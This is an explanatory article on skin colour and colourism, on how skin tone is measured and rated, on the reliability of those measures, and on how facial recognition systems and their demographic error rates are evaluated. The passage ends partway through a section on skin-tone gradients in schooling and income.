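# Skin Colour in Social Outcomes and in the Evaluation of Facial Recognition

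## Skin colour, race and the tasks of face-analysis software

Skin tone is how light or dark a person's skin is. Two bodies of research sort people by it. Sociologists, economists and health researchers compare lighter- and darker-skinned people, often within one racial group, and find that those with darker skin tend to have less schooling, lower pay, worse health and harsher treatment from police and courts. Computer scientists and government testers sort photographs of faces in a similar way to check whether face-processing software makes more mistakes on some people than on others. Their work drew wide attention in 2018, when an audit called Gender Shades reported far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Understanding either body of research requires distinguishing skin colour from race. Understanding the software tests also requires distinguishing between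 several tasks that newspapers and legislators tend to lump together as "facial recognition".

### Skin colour, race and ethnicity

Skin colour varies continuously. Researchers can measure it with the melanin index, which they calculate from how much light the skin reflects. They often take the measurement on the inner upper arm, which gets little sun. A higher index means darker skin.

Skin colour is one of several characteristics that help place a person in a racial category. *Skin Color and Colorism* (Dixon and Telles, 2017), a review of research from around the world, uses a working definition of races as categories of people that are based on appearance or descent and were named and ranked in a European ideology of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, with whites at the top. It also describes the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow's view of race as a "bundle of sticks"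 that includes skin colour, name, dialect, neighbourhood, religion and region of ancestry. These characteristics may suggest different races for the same person, and people may also judge them differently, as when strangers see someone as a different race from the one that person ticks on a form.

US federal statistics define racial categories by people's origins, without reference to skin colour. The Office of Management and Budget's standard for all federal data (OMB, 2024) defines "Black or African American" as people with origins in any of the Black racial groups of Africa, and "Asian" as people with origins in Central, East, Southeast or South Asia. Agencies must let people report their own race wherever possible. OMB, in *The 2024 Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024), describes the categories as "socio-political constructs" and says they are not an attempt to define race biologically.

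Ethnicity is harder to define. In everyday American usage, race implies a physical difference and ethnicity a cultural one. The sociologist Ellis Monk argues in *The Unceasing Significance of Colorism* (2021) that this distinction fails even in the United States, where it originated. Monk cites the "one-drop rule", under which any African ancestor made a person Black, whatever they looked like. OMB now combines race and ethnicity in one question, and forms must not indicate which categories are races and which are ethnicities.

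Full siblings can inherit different pigmentation genes, so one may be visibly darker than the other even though they share their ancestry and usually their surname, home and racial category. If the darker sibling fares worse, the family's race or income cannot easily explain it. *New Evidence of Skin Color Bias and Health Outcomes* (Laidley, Domingue and colleagues, 2019) bases its statistical models on such differences. The comparison is imperfect because siblings can also differ in hair and facial features.

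Brazil's racial categories are colour words, and even siblings may fall into different ones. *Genomic Ancestry, Self-Reported “Color” and Quantitative Measures of Skin Pigmentation*, a study of siblings there, gives average melanin indices of 34.3 for people who called themselves white, 37.2 for brown and 40.3 for black. The spread within each group was about as large as the gap between neighbouring groups, so some "brown" participants had lighter skin than some "white" ones.

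People from South Asia and West Africa can have similar skin tones but be classed as different races. *The Light Skin Allele of SLC24A5 in South Asians and Europeans* reports skin-colour readings from 28 to 79 among 1,674 South Asians, a range three times as wide as that of Europeans or East Asians. The Korku of Maharashtra averaged 53.2 and the Kurumba of Tamil Nadu 56.1. *Native American genetic ancestry and pigmentation allele contributions to skin color* lists averages of 53.4 for Africans in Cape Verde, off the West African coast, 59 for African Americans and 21 for people of European ancestry. On a US form, a Korku man belongs under "Asian" and a Nigerian man of the same shade under "Black". Some individuals and groups overlap in skin tone, but whole regions do not, as the two South Asian samples averaged about 44 and 46, well below the Cape Verdean figure.

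Similar skin colours evolved several times in populations living under similar sunlight, which is why the anthropologist Nina Jablonski, in *Skin* (2012), considers it a mistake to classify humans by colour. In *Skin color and race* (2021), she recounts how European naturalists from Linnaeus onwards treated skin colour as the main physical sign of human groups and attached claims about behaviour and culture to it.

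People use more than colour even when they judge race by eye. Strom, Zebrowitz and colleagues (2012), in *Skin and Bones*, had White American, Black American and Korean students rate 180 faces on how typical they looked of each race. White raters relied more on facial measurements, such as nose width and lip thickness, than on skin tone, while Black raters relied more on skin tone. A "more African" appearance therefore means somewhat different things to different observers, and a study that records only this impression cannot isolate the role of skin tone.

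### Colourism

Colourism is unequal treatment based on skin tone, including among people of the same race. Many scholars use the word more broadly, and Monk gives the common definition as a preference for lighter skin, straight hair and European-looking features over darker skin, kinky hair and African-looking features. Monk adds that darker skin and African-looking features tend to occur together.

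Racism can harm people because of their racial category, whatever their shade, as when an employer turns away every Black applicant. An employer who hires Black staff but picks the lighter-skinned of two equally qualified Black applicants is practising colourism, which a comparison of Black and white hiring rates might miss. The two often combine, and a dark-skinned Black applicant can be disadvantaged by both.

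The preference for lighter skin has several roots. American slaveholders favoured lighter-skinned enslaved people, many of them the children of enslaved women whom white owners had raped, and more often gave them work in the house, a trade, some schooling or their freedom. Lighter-skinned people made up most of the free Black population, were better off when emancipation came, and tended to marry one another, passing the advantage to their children. In Latin America, Spanish and Portuguese colonisers imposed a hierarchy of race and colour, with Europeans at the top and indigenous and Black people at the bottom. But Dixon and Telles also trace preferences for light skin that had little to do with Europe. By the tenth century the Arab trade in enslaved Africans had spread ideas of dark-skinned inferiority around the Indian Ocean and North Africa. In much of Asia pale skin was a sign of class,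 because the poor worked in the sun. European rule later added its own racial ranking to these older preferences, in India for example. In the Philippines, the rankings began under Spanish and then American rule, and East Asian ideas of success and beauty reinforced them more recently.

Dixon and Telles object to separating colour neatly from race because the distinction fits English-speaking countries better than others. Brazilian census takers have asked people for their "color" since 1872, and the question became "color or race" only in 1991. The Brazilian word covers hair, nose and lips as well as skin, so it is close to what English speakers mean by race. In much of Latin America, people rarely use the word "race" for human beings. Where racial groups shade into one another, there is no clear line between discrimination within a race and discrimination between races.

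The objection is a reason not to define colourism purely as bias within a group, but researchers can still measure skin tone and racial category separately. Dixon and Telles themselves report that in Latin America skin tone often predicts social outcomes better than the census category does. *Reimagining “racial” stratification and inequality*, a study of 8,159 people in English-speaking Trinidad and Tobago, for example, splits each person's skin shade into two numbers, the average shade of their racial group and their own distance from that average, and estimates how each relates to schooling. People in racial groups with a darker average shade tended to have less schooling, as did people who were darker than their group's average.

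### What the software does

Face analysis is any automated processing of face images. Buolamwini, Ordóñez and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Recognition Technologies*, a primer for non-specialists, sort it by whether the user wants to know if an image contains a face, what kind of face it is, or whose face it is. Official usage is looser. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, notes that facial recognition has no universally accepted definition. One bill before Congress would extend the term to systems that infer emotion, while another would limit it to establishing identity. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests such systems, split its programme in 2023 into separate tracks for recognition and for analysis such as age estimation.

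Face detection locates the faces in an image, usually by drawing a box around each. It does not name or describe the person. A detector can miss a face or put a box around a patch of background. Later steps usually depend on detection, and a face that the detector misses is not passed on to them.

Gender classification software labels a single face image as male or female. It does not compare the image with a second photograph or a stored identity, and an error is a wrong label. Gender Shades tested this task. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (Pangelinan, Krishnapriya and colleagues, 2023) points out that press coverage mostly failed to distinguish gender classification from recognition. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report by a US expert committee, suggests a reason for the confusion, which is that developers build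 both kinds of software by training neural networks on large sets of labelled faces. But they train the networks for different tasks, so an error rate for guessing gender does not measure how accurately software recognises people.

Face recognition proper takes two forms. In one-to-one verification, a person claims an identity and the system compares their face with a stored image, for example when they unlock a phone or pass through a passport gate. In one-to-many identification, or database search, an operator submits a photograph of an unknown person. The system compares it with a collection of known faces, called the gallery, and returns the most similar ones, though the person may not be in the gallery.

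### From photograph to match

Recognition begins with detection, in which the software finds the face. It then rotates the face upright, crops it and shrinks it, often to 112 by 112 pixels, which is too coarse to show skin pores. A neural network converts the pixels into a list of numbers called a template. ArcFace, a widely used open-source system that Pangelinan and colleagues describe, produces 512 numbers for each face. Developers train the network beforehand on photographs labelled by identity, adjusting it to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. The individual numbers do not correspond to simple features such as the width of a nose.

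Next the software compares two templates and calculates a similarity score. ArcFace uses cosine similarity, which treats each template as an arrow and measures how closely the two arrows point the same way:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. With templates of only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. Real templates have more entries, but the calculation is the same.

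Each developer scores faces on its own scale; some scales run from 0 to 100 and one from 0 to 19,000. The National Academies therefore warn against reading scores as probabilities. A score of 0.96 does not mean a 96 per cent chance that the faces belong to one person. A low score may come from two different people, or from one person if a photograph is blurred.

To turn a score into a decision, the owner of the system sets a match threshold, often on the supplier's advice. The system treats two images as the same person if their score reaches the threshold. It can then go wrong in two ways. A false match joins two different people, and a false non-match fails to join two images of one person. Suppose an imaginary system with scores from 0 to 100 makes four comparisons:

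| Comparison | Score | Threshold of 70 | Threshold of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, and Anna in a badly lit photograph | 72 | Correct match | False non-match |
| Ben, and Ben a year later | 94 | Correct match | Correct match |
| Anna and her cousin Clara | 78 | False match | Correct non-match |
| Ben and a stranger | 35 | Correct non-match | Correct non-match |

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between photographs of the same person that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold from 70 to 80 lowers the false match rate from one in two to zero, but raises the false non-match rate from zero to one in two. No threshold gets all four comparisons right, because the system scores Anna as more similar to her cousin than to a bad photograph of herself. Buolamwini and colleagues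 illustrate the same trade-off with five pairs of photographs, where a threshold of 90 removes every false match but produces two false non-matches.

A single "accuracy" figure is not very informative. Testers usually set the threshold to produce a chosen false match rate, such as 1 in 10,000, and report the false non-match rate at that threshold.

When software searches a gallery, every face in it is another chance of a false match. If a system had a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 and each comparison were independent, a search of a 10,000-face gallery for someone not in it would return at least one wrong face with probability 1 − (0.9999)^10,000, or about 63 per cent. The false positive identification rate is the share of such searches that return a candidate. Operators can keep it low by raising the threshold as the gallery grows, and the National Academies note that a slight rise is usually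 enough, except where the gallery contains the searched person's identical twin. Police investigators generally search without a threshold, so the system returns a fixed number of candidates whether or not the right person is among them, and a human reviewer has to decide whether any of them matches.

### Cause or marker

A system's owner usually applies one threshold to everyone. If pairs of different people in one group tend to score higher than pairs in another, that group will have more false matches. Even if the group has darker skin on average, skin tone is not necessarily the cause of the higher scores. Dark skin might cause errors, for instance if a camera underexposes it, but groups that differ in skin tone also differ in face shape and hairstyle. Pangelinan and colleagues observe that comparing African American with white faces mixes these differences together.

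Social researchers face the same difficulty in explaining a pay gap between lighter- and darker-skinned workers. An employer may be reacting to an applicant's skin tone, or to the hair and features that tend to accompany it. The darker-skinned applicant may also come from a poorer family, because light-skinned families have passed down advantages since slavery. In that case, the gap could persist even if no employer today noticed skin tone. For both wages and false matches, the question is whether the result would change if only the person's skin tone were different.

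## How skin colour is judged and measured

Researchers use "skin colour" for at least four things: the light a person's skin reflects, the skin's colour in a photograph, the shade an observer assigns to the person, and the shade people assign to themselves. A woman's skin may look darker in one photograph than in another just because the room was dimmer. An interviewer may match her to shade 6 on a chart while she matches herself to shade 4.

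The measure a study needs depends on its question. Employers who discriminate by skin tone react to what they see, so research on discrimination needs observers' ratings. A camera that underexposes dark skin responds to reflected light, so an engineer looking for that fault needs an instrument reading. Software that analyses an existing photograph receives only the pixels, so *Beyond Skin Tone* (Thong, Joniak and Xiang, 2023) measures "apparent" skin colour, meaning the colour in the image, regardless of how the person looks in daylight. Self-ratings suit questions about identity and about how people think others see them. Researchers often have only one of the four measures and use it in place of another.

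### Reading light from the skin

A spectrophotometer shines light on a patch of skin and records how much the skin reflects at each visible wavelength. A colorimeter concentrates on certain wavelengths, which makes it smaller and cheaper. Gordon, Branigan and colleagues tried a spectrophotometer that cost just under $1,000 and a colorimeter that cost under $100 in *Measuring Skin Color*. The devices touch the skin and supply their own light, so room lighting has little effect.

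Both kinds of device can report a colour as three numbers in a system called CIELAB. L is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The number a runs from green to red and b from blue to yellow, and both are positive for human skin. The International Commission on Illumination defined the system in 1976 so that the distance between two colours would roughly match the difference people see:

ΔE = √((L₁ − L₂)² + (a₁ − a₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)²)

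Even with a good instrument, a person's measured skin colour varies across the body. *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2024), funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, measured both sides of volunteers' faces and found an average colour distance of 3.5 between left and right. Sun exposure makes a larger difference. *Validity of a Self-Assessment Skin Tone Palette Compared to a Colorimeter* (Martin, Zaman and colleagues, 2023) measured 188 people in Arizona and found that the men had an average melanin index of 41.2 on the inner upper arm and 52.7 on the forearm. Because it gets less sun, the inner arm is the better site for studying inherited colour, while the face is the better site for testing a camera.

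An instrument can also only be used when the person is present, so it cannot measure people in old photographs. Taking one to thousands of survey interviews is expensive and requires training. Most researchers therefore ask someone to choose a skin colour category.

### Scales and palettes

| Scale | Steps | Original purpose | Where researchers use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick skin type | 6 | Predicting how skin reacts to ultraviolet light | Dermatology, tests of face analysis |
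| Massey–Martin scale | 10 | The New Immigrant Survey in the United States | US social surveys |
| PERLA palette | 11 | The Project on Ethnicity and Race in Latin America | Latin American surveys |
| Monk Skin Tone scale | 10 | Covering a wider range of skin tones than Fitzpatrick | Image collections, Google products |
| Colorimetric Skin Tone scale | 10 | Matching instrument readings of faces | Tests of cameras and face recognition |

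The Massey–Martin scale originally showed ten drawn hands, each with a shirt sleeve. Critics objected that the drawing suggested gender and social class, and later surveys have used plain colours. In the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, interviewers had to memorise the scale and rate people after leaving the interview. The PERLA palette adds some variation in redness and yellowness, which its designers wanted for Latin American populations. Gordon and colleagues found that it also separated the lightest-skinned people better than Massey–Martin did.

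The Monk Skin Tone scale comes as shaded spheres for people labelling photographs and as flat swatches for researchers who need exact colour values. Google has not published how its designers chose the ten colours. Cook and colleagues asked volunteers to pick their own shade, then compared each swatch with the average measured skin colour of the people who chose it. Only three of the ten Monk swatches came within a colour distance of 15 from that average, and the lighter swatches matched worst. Cook and colleagues had built the rival Colorimetric scale from 2,517 instrument readings of faces, and eight of its ten swatches came within 15 when shown on a white background. The comparison favours the Colorimetric scale because it was fitted to the same kind of reading, but the results still show that a Monk rating is a poor substitute for a measurement of light skin.

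Under good conditions, skin colour ratings broadly agree with instrument readings. Gordon and colleagues chose 46 students with a wide range of skin tones and had staff and the students themselves rate those tones on two survey scales in a room with fixed lighting. Ratings on both scales rose steadily as the instrument readings got darker, and different raters were highly consistent. Martin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between the shade people chose for themselves from a nine-shade palette and the melanin index of their inner arm, although fewer than 2 per cent of participants chose any of the three darkest shades. Skin colour is harder to rate in ordinary survey interviews, where the light changes and raters have to remember the scale.

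### Why the Fitzpatrick scale fits badly

The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised his scale in 1975 to help doctors choose doses of ultraviolet therapy. Type I skin always burns and never tans, while type VI never burns. The first version had four types, all for white patients, and Fitzpatrick later added types V and VI for brown and black skin. Four of the six types therefore cover lighter skin, and much of the world's variation in skin tone falls into the last two.

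Questions about burning and tanning also do not rank people by skin colour. Martin and colleagues asked participants how deeply they tanned and measured the melanin index of their forearms. The average was 50.2 for deep tanners and 46.4 for mild tanners, but those who answered "no tan" were the darkest, at 51.5. That answer covers both very fair people who cannot tan and dark-skinned people who do not try to.

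When Cook and colleagues had about 1,750 volunteers rate themselves, measured skin colour and race together explained 30 per cent of the variation in Fitzpatrick answers. A similar model explained 57 per cent of the variation on the Monk scale. With race and hue held constant, a difference of 14.7 units of lightness corresponded to one Fitzpatrick step. The volunteers' skin lightness ranged from about 30 to 70, which corresponds to fewer than three steps on the six-type scale.

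Researchers who label photographs with the Fitzpatrick scale usually skip its sunburn questions and match faces to six coloured patches. Fitzpatrick's original paper had no patches, and Cu, Dundas and colleagues (2025), in *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales*, took theirs from the internet because there was no official set. The patches can still be used to separate very light faces from very dark ones, but a reader who sees "type IV" in an image collection cannot tell how the person's skin reacts to sun or exactly what colour it is.

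### Calculating skin tone from a photograph

Software can avoid human raters by averaging the skin pixels in a photograph and converting the result to CIELAB. The individual typology angle then turns lightness and yellowness into one number:

angle = arctan((L − 50) / b) × 180/π

The last factor converts radians to degrees. On a graph with b along the bottom and L up the side, the result is the angle of a line drawn from the point b = 0, L = 50 to the colour of the skin. Lighter skin gives a higher angle. For a face with L = 40 and b = 15, the fraction is −10/15 and the angle is about −34°.

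Dermatologists usually divide the angles into very light, light, intermediate, tan, brown and dark, with boundaries at 55°, 41°, 28°, 10° and −30°. Some researchers use only the boundary at 28° and call everyone above it light and everyone below it dark. Changing nothing but the photograph can move the same face across several of these boundaries:

| Photograph of the same face | L | b | Angle | Six bands | Two groups |
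|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 15 | −34° | Dark | Dark |
| Yellower light | 40 | 20 | −27° | Brown | Dark |
| Brighter | 55 | 15 | 18° | Tan | Dark |
| Brighter still | 60 | 15 | 34° | Intermediate | Light |

Brightening the face from 40 to 55 moves it from dark to tan, skipping brown. In a real photograph, changing the exposure would also alter b. Brightness shifts this large are realistic. When Cook and colleagues photographed the same eight people with three cameras on the same day, the faces came out 21.7 units darker on one camera than on another.

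Skin colour is easier to measure from a photograph that includes an object of known colour. In *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications*, Krishnapriya, King and Bowyer (2021) used police-style photographs taken against a standard grey background, which should measure 119 in each of the red, green and blue channels. If a photograph's background averaged 140 in red, they multiplied all its red values by 119/140, or 0.85, and corrected green and blue in the same way. After this correction, the typology angle gave the same label on a six-step scale as a panel of human raters for about 55 per cent of the images, and a label within one step for at least 96 per cent. However, they had replaced the published boundaries between steps with ones that suited these photographs, and most pictures on the internet have no grey background.

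The angle also ignores redness, and Cook and colleagues object that its fixed reference point of L = 50 has no theoretical basis. Thong and colleagues suggest reporting lightness together with a hue angle, arctan(b/a), which rises as skin turns from red towards yellow. When b is 15, for example, lowering a from 15 to 9 raises the hue angle from 45° to 59°. They divide red skin from yellow at 55° and light skin from dark at L = 60. Of 30,000 celebrity photographs in a widely used collection, 47 per cent fell in the light and red group and only 6 per cent in the dark and yellow group. Measuring lightness alone would not have shown how small the dark and yellow group was. Thong and colleagues also found that some software tended to predict that people with redder skin were more likely to be smiling.

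Hue matters much less when people do the rating. In the self-ratings Cook and colleagues collected, the largest hue difference between any two volunteers corresponded to little more than one step on a ten-step palette. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) treats skin tone as a continuous quantity, which avoids fixed boundaries, but it still depends on colours that another program extracted from photographs.

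### How far raters agree

Krishnapriya and colleagues had three people independently assign Fitzpatrick types to photographs of African American men taken from an experiment on false matches. All three agreed on 36 per cent of the 982 images in one set and 31 per cent of the 967 in another. Two of the three agreed on nearly all the rest. Showing the raters example faces for each type did not make them more consistent, and correcting the colours helped only slightly. On the corrected images, every pair of raters agreed to within one step at least 89 per cent of the time.

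Cu and colleagues found a similar problem at a San Francisco veterans' hospital. They photographed the forehead and both cheeks of 90 patients, and three annotators each rated every image three times on both the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales, giving 810 ratings per annotator on each scale. Each annotator rated the same image consistently, but the annotators disagreed with one another. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, one pair scored about 0.63 and another about 0.3 on both scales. All three still put the patients in nearly the same order from light to dark, so much of the disagreement came from where each annotator set the boundaries between categories. This matters less in a study that only ranks people than in one that counts how many are "type V or darker".

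The patients also rated themselves. Annotators tended to rate patients who chose a light shade as darker than the patients rated themselves, and those who chose a dark shade as lighter. Cu and colleagues suggest that annotators favour the middle of a scale. Random error alone would produce some of this pattern, because a patient who picks the lightest or darkest shade by mistake can differ from the annotators in only one direction. The patients had no mirror, and may have been thinking of their arms while the annotators looked at their cheeks.

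Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, report much better agreement. The team, mostly at Google, trained annotators in Brazil, Ghana, Hungary, India and the Philippines on the Monk scale and collected 25 ratings for each of 1,515 photographs of 19 people. For 18 of the 19 people, the median rating was within one step of the label Ellis Monk had approved. Within each region, the annotators' intraclass correlation for each person was between 0.86 and 0.94.

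An intraclass correlation depends on who is in the photographs as well as on the raters. In its simplest form it is

variation between people / (variation between people + variation from rater error)

The correlation between raters depends on how much the skin colour of the people photographed varies, as well as on rater error. Suppose rater error has a variance of 1. If the people are spread evenly over all ten steps of the scale, the variance between them is 8.25 and the correlation is 8.25/9.25, or 0.89. If most of them have similar skin, with a variance of 2, the same rater error gives a correlation of only 0.67. Schumann and colleagues chose 19 people to cover the whole scale, whereas nearly half of the San Francisco patients were white. This difference may account for part of the gap between the studies, as may the training that the Google team's annotators received and the whole photographs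 they saw.

Schumann and colleagues recommend using at least ten raters from five regions, rather than the usual three raters, for photographs of uncertain quality. In *Skin Deep*, Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023) reviewed 50 computer vision papers from 2017 to 2022 that labelled skin tone. Only nine described the procedure, analysed disagreement and reported how many people had each tone. Barrett and colleagues also ran an experiment with 165 people, in which agreement changed with the order in which the scale was shown and with whether the image showed a face.

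### What shifts a skin-colour appraisal

Averaging ratings from more people removes their individual quirks but leaves any bias they share. The largest such bias comes from the race of the person in the picture. Cook and colleagues asked 1,523 people to rate photographs of four Black and four white subjects whose skin they had measured with a colorimeter. At the same measured lightness, Asian, Black, Hispanic and white raters all placed the Black subjects about two steps darker on a ten-step scale. The study used only eight faces, and the subjects' features or hair may have added to the effect, but laboratory experiments have found a similar bias. Daniel Levin and Mahzarin Banaji found that people judged Black faces darker than white ones even in greyscale images that controlled for lightness. *Contextual Effects in Face Lightness Perception Are Not Expertise-Dependent*, a later set of experiments,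 found errors of similar size in two groups of observers who differed in race.

Raters largely correct for bad photographs. The cameras that Cook and colleagues used changed the lightness of a face by up to about 23 units, but ratings moved by the equivalent of only 5 or 6. People evidently use the rest of the picture to allow for the lighting, which a pixel average cannot do. The screen background can still bias their ratings. Volunteers rating themselves chose a shade about one step lighter on the Colorimetric scale when the palette was on white than when it was on grey.

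The rater's own race has a smaller effect. Laidley and colleagues cite a 2002 study by the sociologist Mark Hill, who found that white interviewers tended to rate Black respondents as darker than Black interviewers did. In the photograph experiment, Black raters likewise gave ratings about a third of a step lighter than white raters did. Ratings also vary by the rater's country. Photographers in India placed one person in the Google team's photographs at 3 to 5 on the Monk scale, while photographers in the United States placed the same person at 5 to 7. *What is socially constructed about race* reports that, compared with American respondents, Japanese respondents gave Asian and Black faces slightly darker scores and Swedish respondents gave Black and Latino faces slightly lighter ones.

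Information other than the skin itself can also change how raters judge its colour. Schumann and colleagues cite an experiment in which Denia Garcia and Maria Abascal attached racially distinctive names to faces, as evidence that the ethnicity a rater infers affects the skin tone the rater sees. They also cite research finding that political loyalties influenced how people perceived a biracial candidate's skin. Names are a strong clue to ethnicity. In *Inter-Observer Agreement on Subjects' Race and Race-Informative Characteristics* (2011), Edgar, Daneshvari and colleagues had observers judge race from 1,919 orthodontic records containing names, addresses and photographs. The observers most often agreed that the name had been informative, especially for Asian and Hispanic patients. They tended to agree on the importance of skin colour only when they also agreed that the patient was European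 American.

Interviewers usually know a respondent's name before they rate the person's skin colour, and may also have seen the person's home and asked about schooling and income. Castillo and Salgado (2026) point out in *Beyond pigmentocracy* that interviewers in AmericasBarometer, a survey covering most of Latin America, record skin colour only after the interview. If interviewers see prosperous people as lighter than they are, the ratings will exaggerate the link between light skin and prosperity. Random error usually makes a real link look weaker, so unreliable ratings alone do not show that a reported gap is too large. Castillo and Salgado adjust for interviewers' rating habits in their estimates of schooling gaps.

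It is unclear how much of the inconsistency in surveys comes from the scales themselves. Hannon and DeFina (2016), in *Reliability Concerns in Measuring Respondent Skin Tone by Interviewer Observation*, compared ratings of the same people in different rounds of the General Social Survey and found that the ratings often changed. But the interviewer, lighting, clothing and season could also have changed between rounds. Gordon and colleagues got steadier results in a single room, which suggests that much of the inconsistency comes from the conditions of the interview. They recommend using instruments when a survey can collect only one reading per person.

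These biases matter less in some comparisons than in others. If observers rate all Black faces two steps darker than the instrument readings, the order within a group of Black respondents stays the same, and a study of colourism among them can still work. Comparing Black and white people by rated skin tone is riskier because race has already influenced the ratings. This may be acceptable in a study of discrimination, since employers probably see faces with the same bias. But an engineer who uses such ratings to test a camera could attribute an error to skin tone when it results from face shape or some other difference between the groups.

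### Skin colour and racial identity in Brazil

In Brazil, racial categories can correspond only loosely to skin tone. *Racial Ambiguity Among the Brazilian Population* found that interviewers and respondents in a survey of Brazilian cities chose the same category (white, brown or black) in 79 per cent of cases. *Does it Matter Who Answers the Race Question* argues that a person's own choice of category may be an especially poor guide to their treatment in the labour market, because it can reflect political consciousness, friendships and cultural practices that an employer does not notice.

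Brazilians with medium or dark skin have also become more likely to call themselves black. *The changing relationship between racial identity and skin color in Brazil* (Freeman, Telles and Goldberg, 2024) analysed 8,804 responses from six survey rounds between 2010 and 2023, in which interviewers rated skin colour on the PERLA palette. The predicted share calling themselves black rose from 8 to 31 per cent among people with medium skin, and from 56 to 74 per cent among people with dark skin. Over these years Brazil reserved places for black, brown and indigenous applicants at federal universities and in the civil service, and black identity gained prestige. Earlier research had described "money whitening", in which Brazilians who became richer moved into a lighter racial category, but more recent studies find the reverse.

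Interviewers' ratings moved in the other direction, with the share of respondents rated light-skinned rising from 36 per cent in 2010 to 43 per cent in 2023. The population's skin colour is unlikely to have changed that much in 13 years, so Freeman and colleagues repeated the analysis with the distribution of skin colour held at its 2023 level. The results for medium and dark skin barely changed. But the share of light-skinned people calling themselves brown now rose only from 30 to 35 per cent, compared with 22 to 38 per cent in the original analysis. Much of the original rise had come from interviewers using the palette differently. Comparing black and white Brazilians' incomes in 2010 and 2023 would therefore partly compare different sets of people.

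### Automatic skin-tone labelling

Large image collections contain too many faces for panels of ten raters, so several teams have trained software to assign the labels. Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) released 42,313 photographs of 3,564 people, labelled on the Monk scale, in *Skin Tone in the Wild*. They took the images from existing face collections and gave each person one label for all of their photographs, so that software would have to learn to ignore differences in lighting. One annotator labelled everyone, and two others checked 1,000 people, 100 for each tone. Raters agreed exactly 38.8 per cent of the time and to within one step 88 per cent of the time.

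The team's model, SkinToneNet, chose the right label for 43 per cent of test images and came within one step for 87 per cent. Random guessing would score 10 and 28 per cent. The model matched the labels about as well as human raters matched one another. Its accuracy was lower on some photographs from other collections, falling on one collection to 26 per cent exact and 71 per cent within one step. Harsh shadows, overexposure and coloured light still caused errors.

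Matias and colleagues also found a likely reason for claims of near-perfect accuracy in earlier work. One version of their model scored about 90 per cent when photographs of the same person appeared in both the training and test sets, but only 36 per cent on people who were not in the training set. It had apparently learned to recognise individuals and reproduce their labels. To avoid this in their main tests, they kept each person in only one set.

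Lu (2025), in *TrueSkin*, first tried to label photographs on the Monk scale and a 36-shade scale, but six annotators reached a valid consensus on fewer than 30 per cent. Lu then switched to six descriptive categories and kept only the images on which at least four annotators agreed. Five open image-and-text models from 2024 and early 2025 labelled between 40 and 49 per cent of these images correctly, and often mistook intermediate tones for lighter ones. A method based on the typology angle labelled 25 per cent correctly, and a model that Lu trained on the collection labelled 74 per cent correctly. About three-quarters of the 7,299 images were computer-generated. Discarding the disputed images also made the test easier than ordinary labelling.

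Automatic labels are most useful for rough checks, such as whether a face collection contains many dark-skinned people. They are much less reliable for comparing neighbouring shades. They can also leave people out. Schumann and colleagues warn that if face detection fails more often for some skin tones, the people it misses will be absent from the test meant to reveal the problem.

### The objection to palettes

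Some critics see matching people to a colour chart as a return to racial classification. Early anthropologists used a similar method, holding the 36 glass tiles of Felix von Luschan's chart against people's skin and using the results to sort populations into races. A modern chart could again make colour seem a natural way to divide people, and software that detects skin tone could help someone search for or exclude people by it.

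Defenders reply that people already treat others differently by skin tone, and that refusing to record it only hides the consequences. Castillo and Salgado note that broad census categories conceal large differences in colour, schooling and income within them. A palette can show those differences without assigning anyone to a race, since people of several races may match the same shade. But raters separate shade from race less neatly than defenders assume, as the two-step gap between Black and white faces shows. Barrett and colleagues found that many computer vision papers also conflated the two.

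Schumann and colleagues accept that others could misuse skin-tone analysis but judge that the benefits for fairness research outweigh the risk. Everyone in their photographs consented to the release, and the licence forbids training models on the images. Matias and colleagues allowed training on their collection because such licences had held back work on automatic labelling. Palettes are easier to defend in surveys and audits that publish only group results than in a tool that anyone can use to label an individual's face, particularly when the label is often off by one step on the scale.

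## Skin tone and life outcomes: schooling, pay, health and punishment

A skin-colour gradient is a steady change in an outcome, such as pay, from lighter to darker skin. It differs from a racial gap, which is the difference between the averages for two races. In two hypothetical towns, white workers earn $25 an hour on average and Black workers earn $20. In the first town, Black workers of every shade earn $20. The second has equal numbers of light-, medium- and dark-skinned Black workers, who earn $23, $20 and $17. The racial gap is $5 in both towns, but only the second has a skin-colour gradient among Black workers.

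Researchers usually estimate a gradient by fitting an equation to survey data:

outcome = a + b × shade + controls

The coefficient b is the average change in the outcome for each step darker on a skin-tone scale, among people who are alike on the controls, such as age and schooling. For yes-or-no outcomes such as arrest, researchers usually report the change in the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If police have arrested a third of a group, the odds of arrest are 0.5. A 14 per cent increase raises the odds to 0.57, which means that police have arrested 36 per cent of the group instead of 33.

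### Schooling, work and marriage

Much of the evidence on Black Americans comes from the National Survey of American Life, which was based on home interviews between 2001 and 2003. Black interviewers rated the skin tone of Black respondents. Monk (2014), in *Skin tone stratification among black Americans, 2001-2003*, used the survey to check whether the differences by skin tone that earlier researchers had found in data from 1950 to 1980 still existed. Skin tone still predicted schooling, household income, occupational status and spouses' schooling.

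The analysis covered about 3,100 Black adults born in the United States. The lightest-skinned had over a year more schooling than the darkest-skinned. Among people of the same age, sex, marital status, region and mother's education, each step darker on a five-step scale was associated with 0.119 fewer years of schooling, or nearly six months over the four steps from lightest to darkest. Mother's education is only a rough measure of family background, so family background may explain some of the remaining difference.

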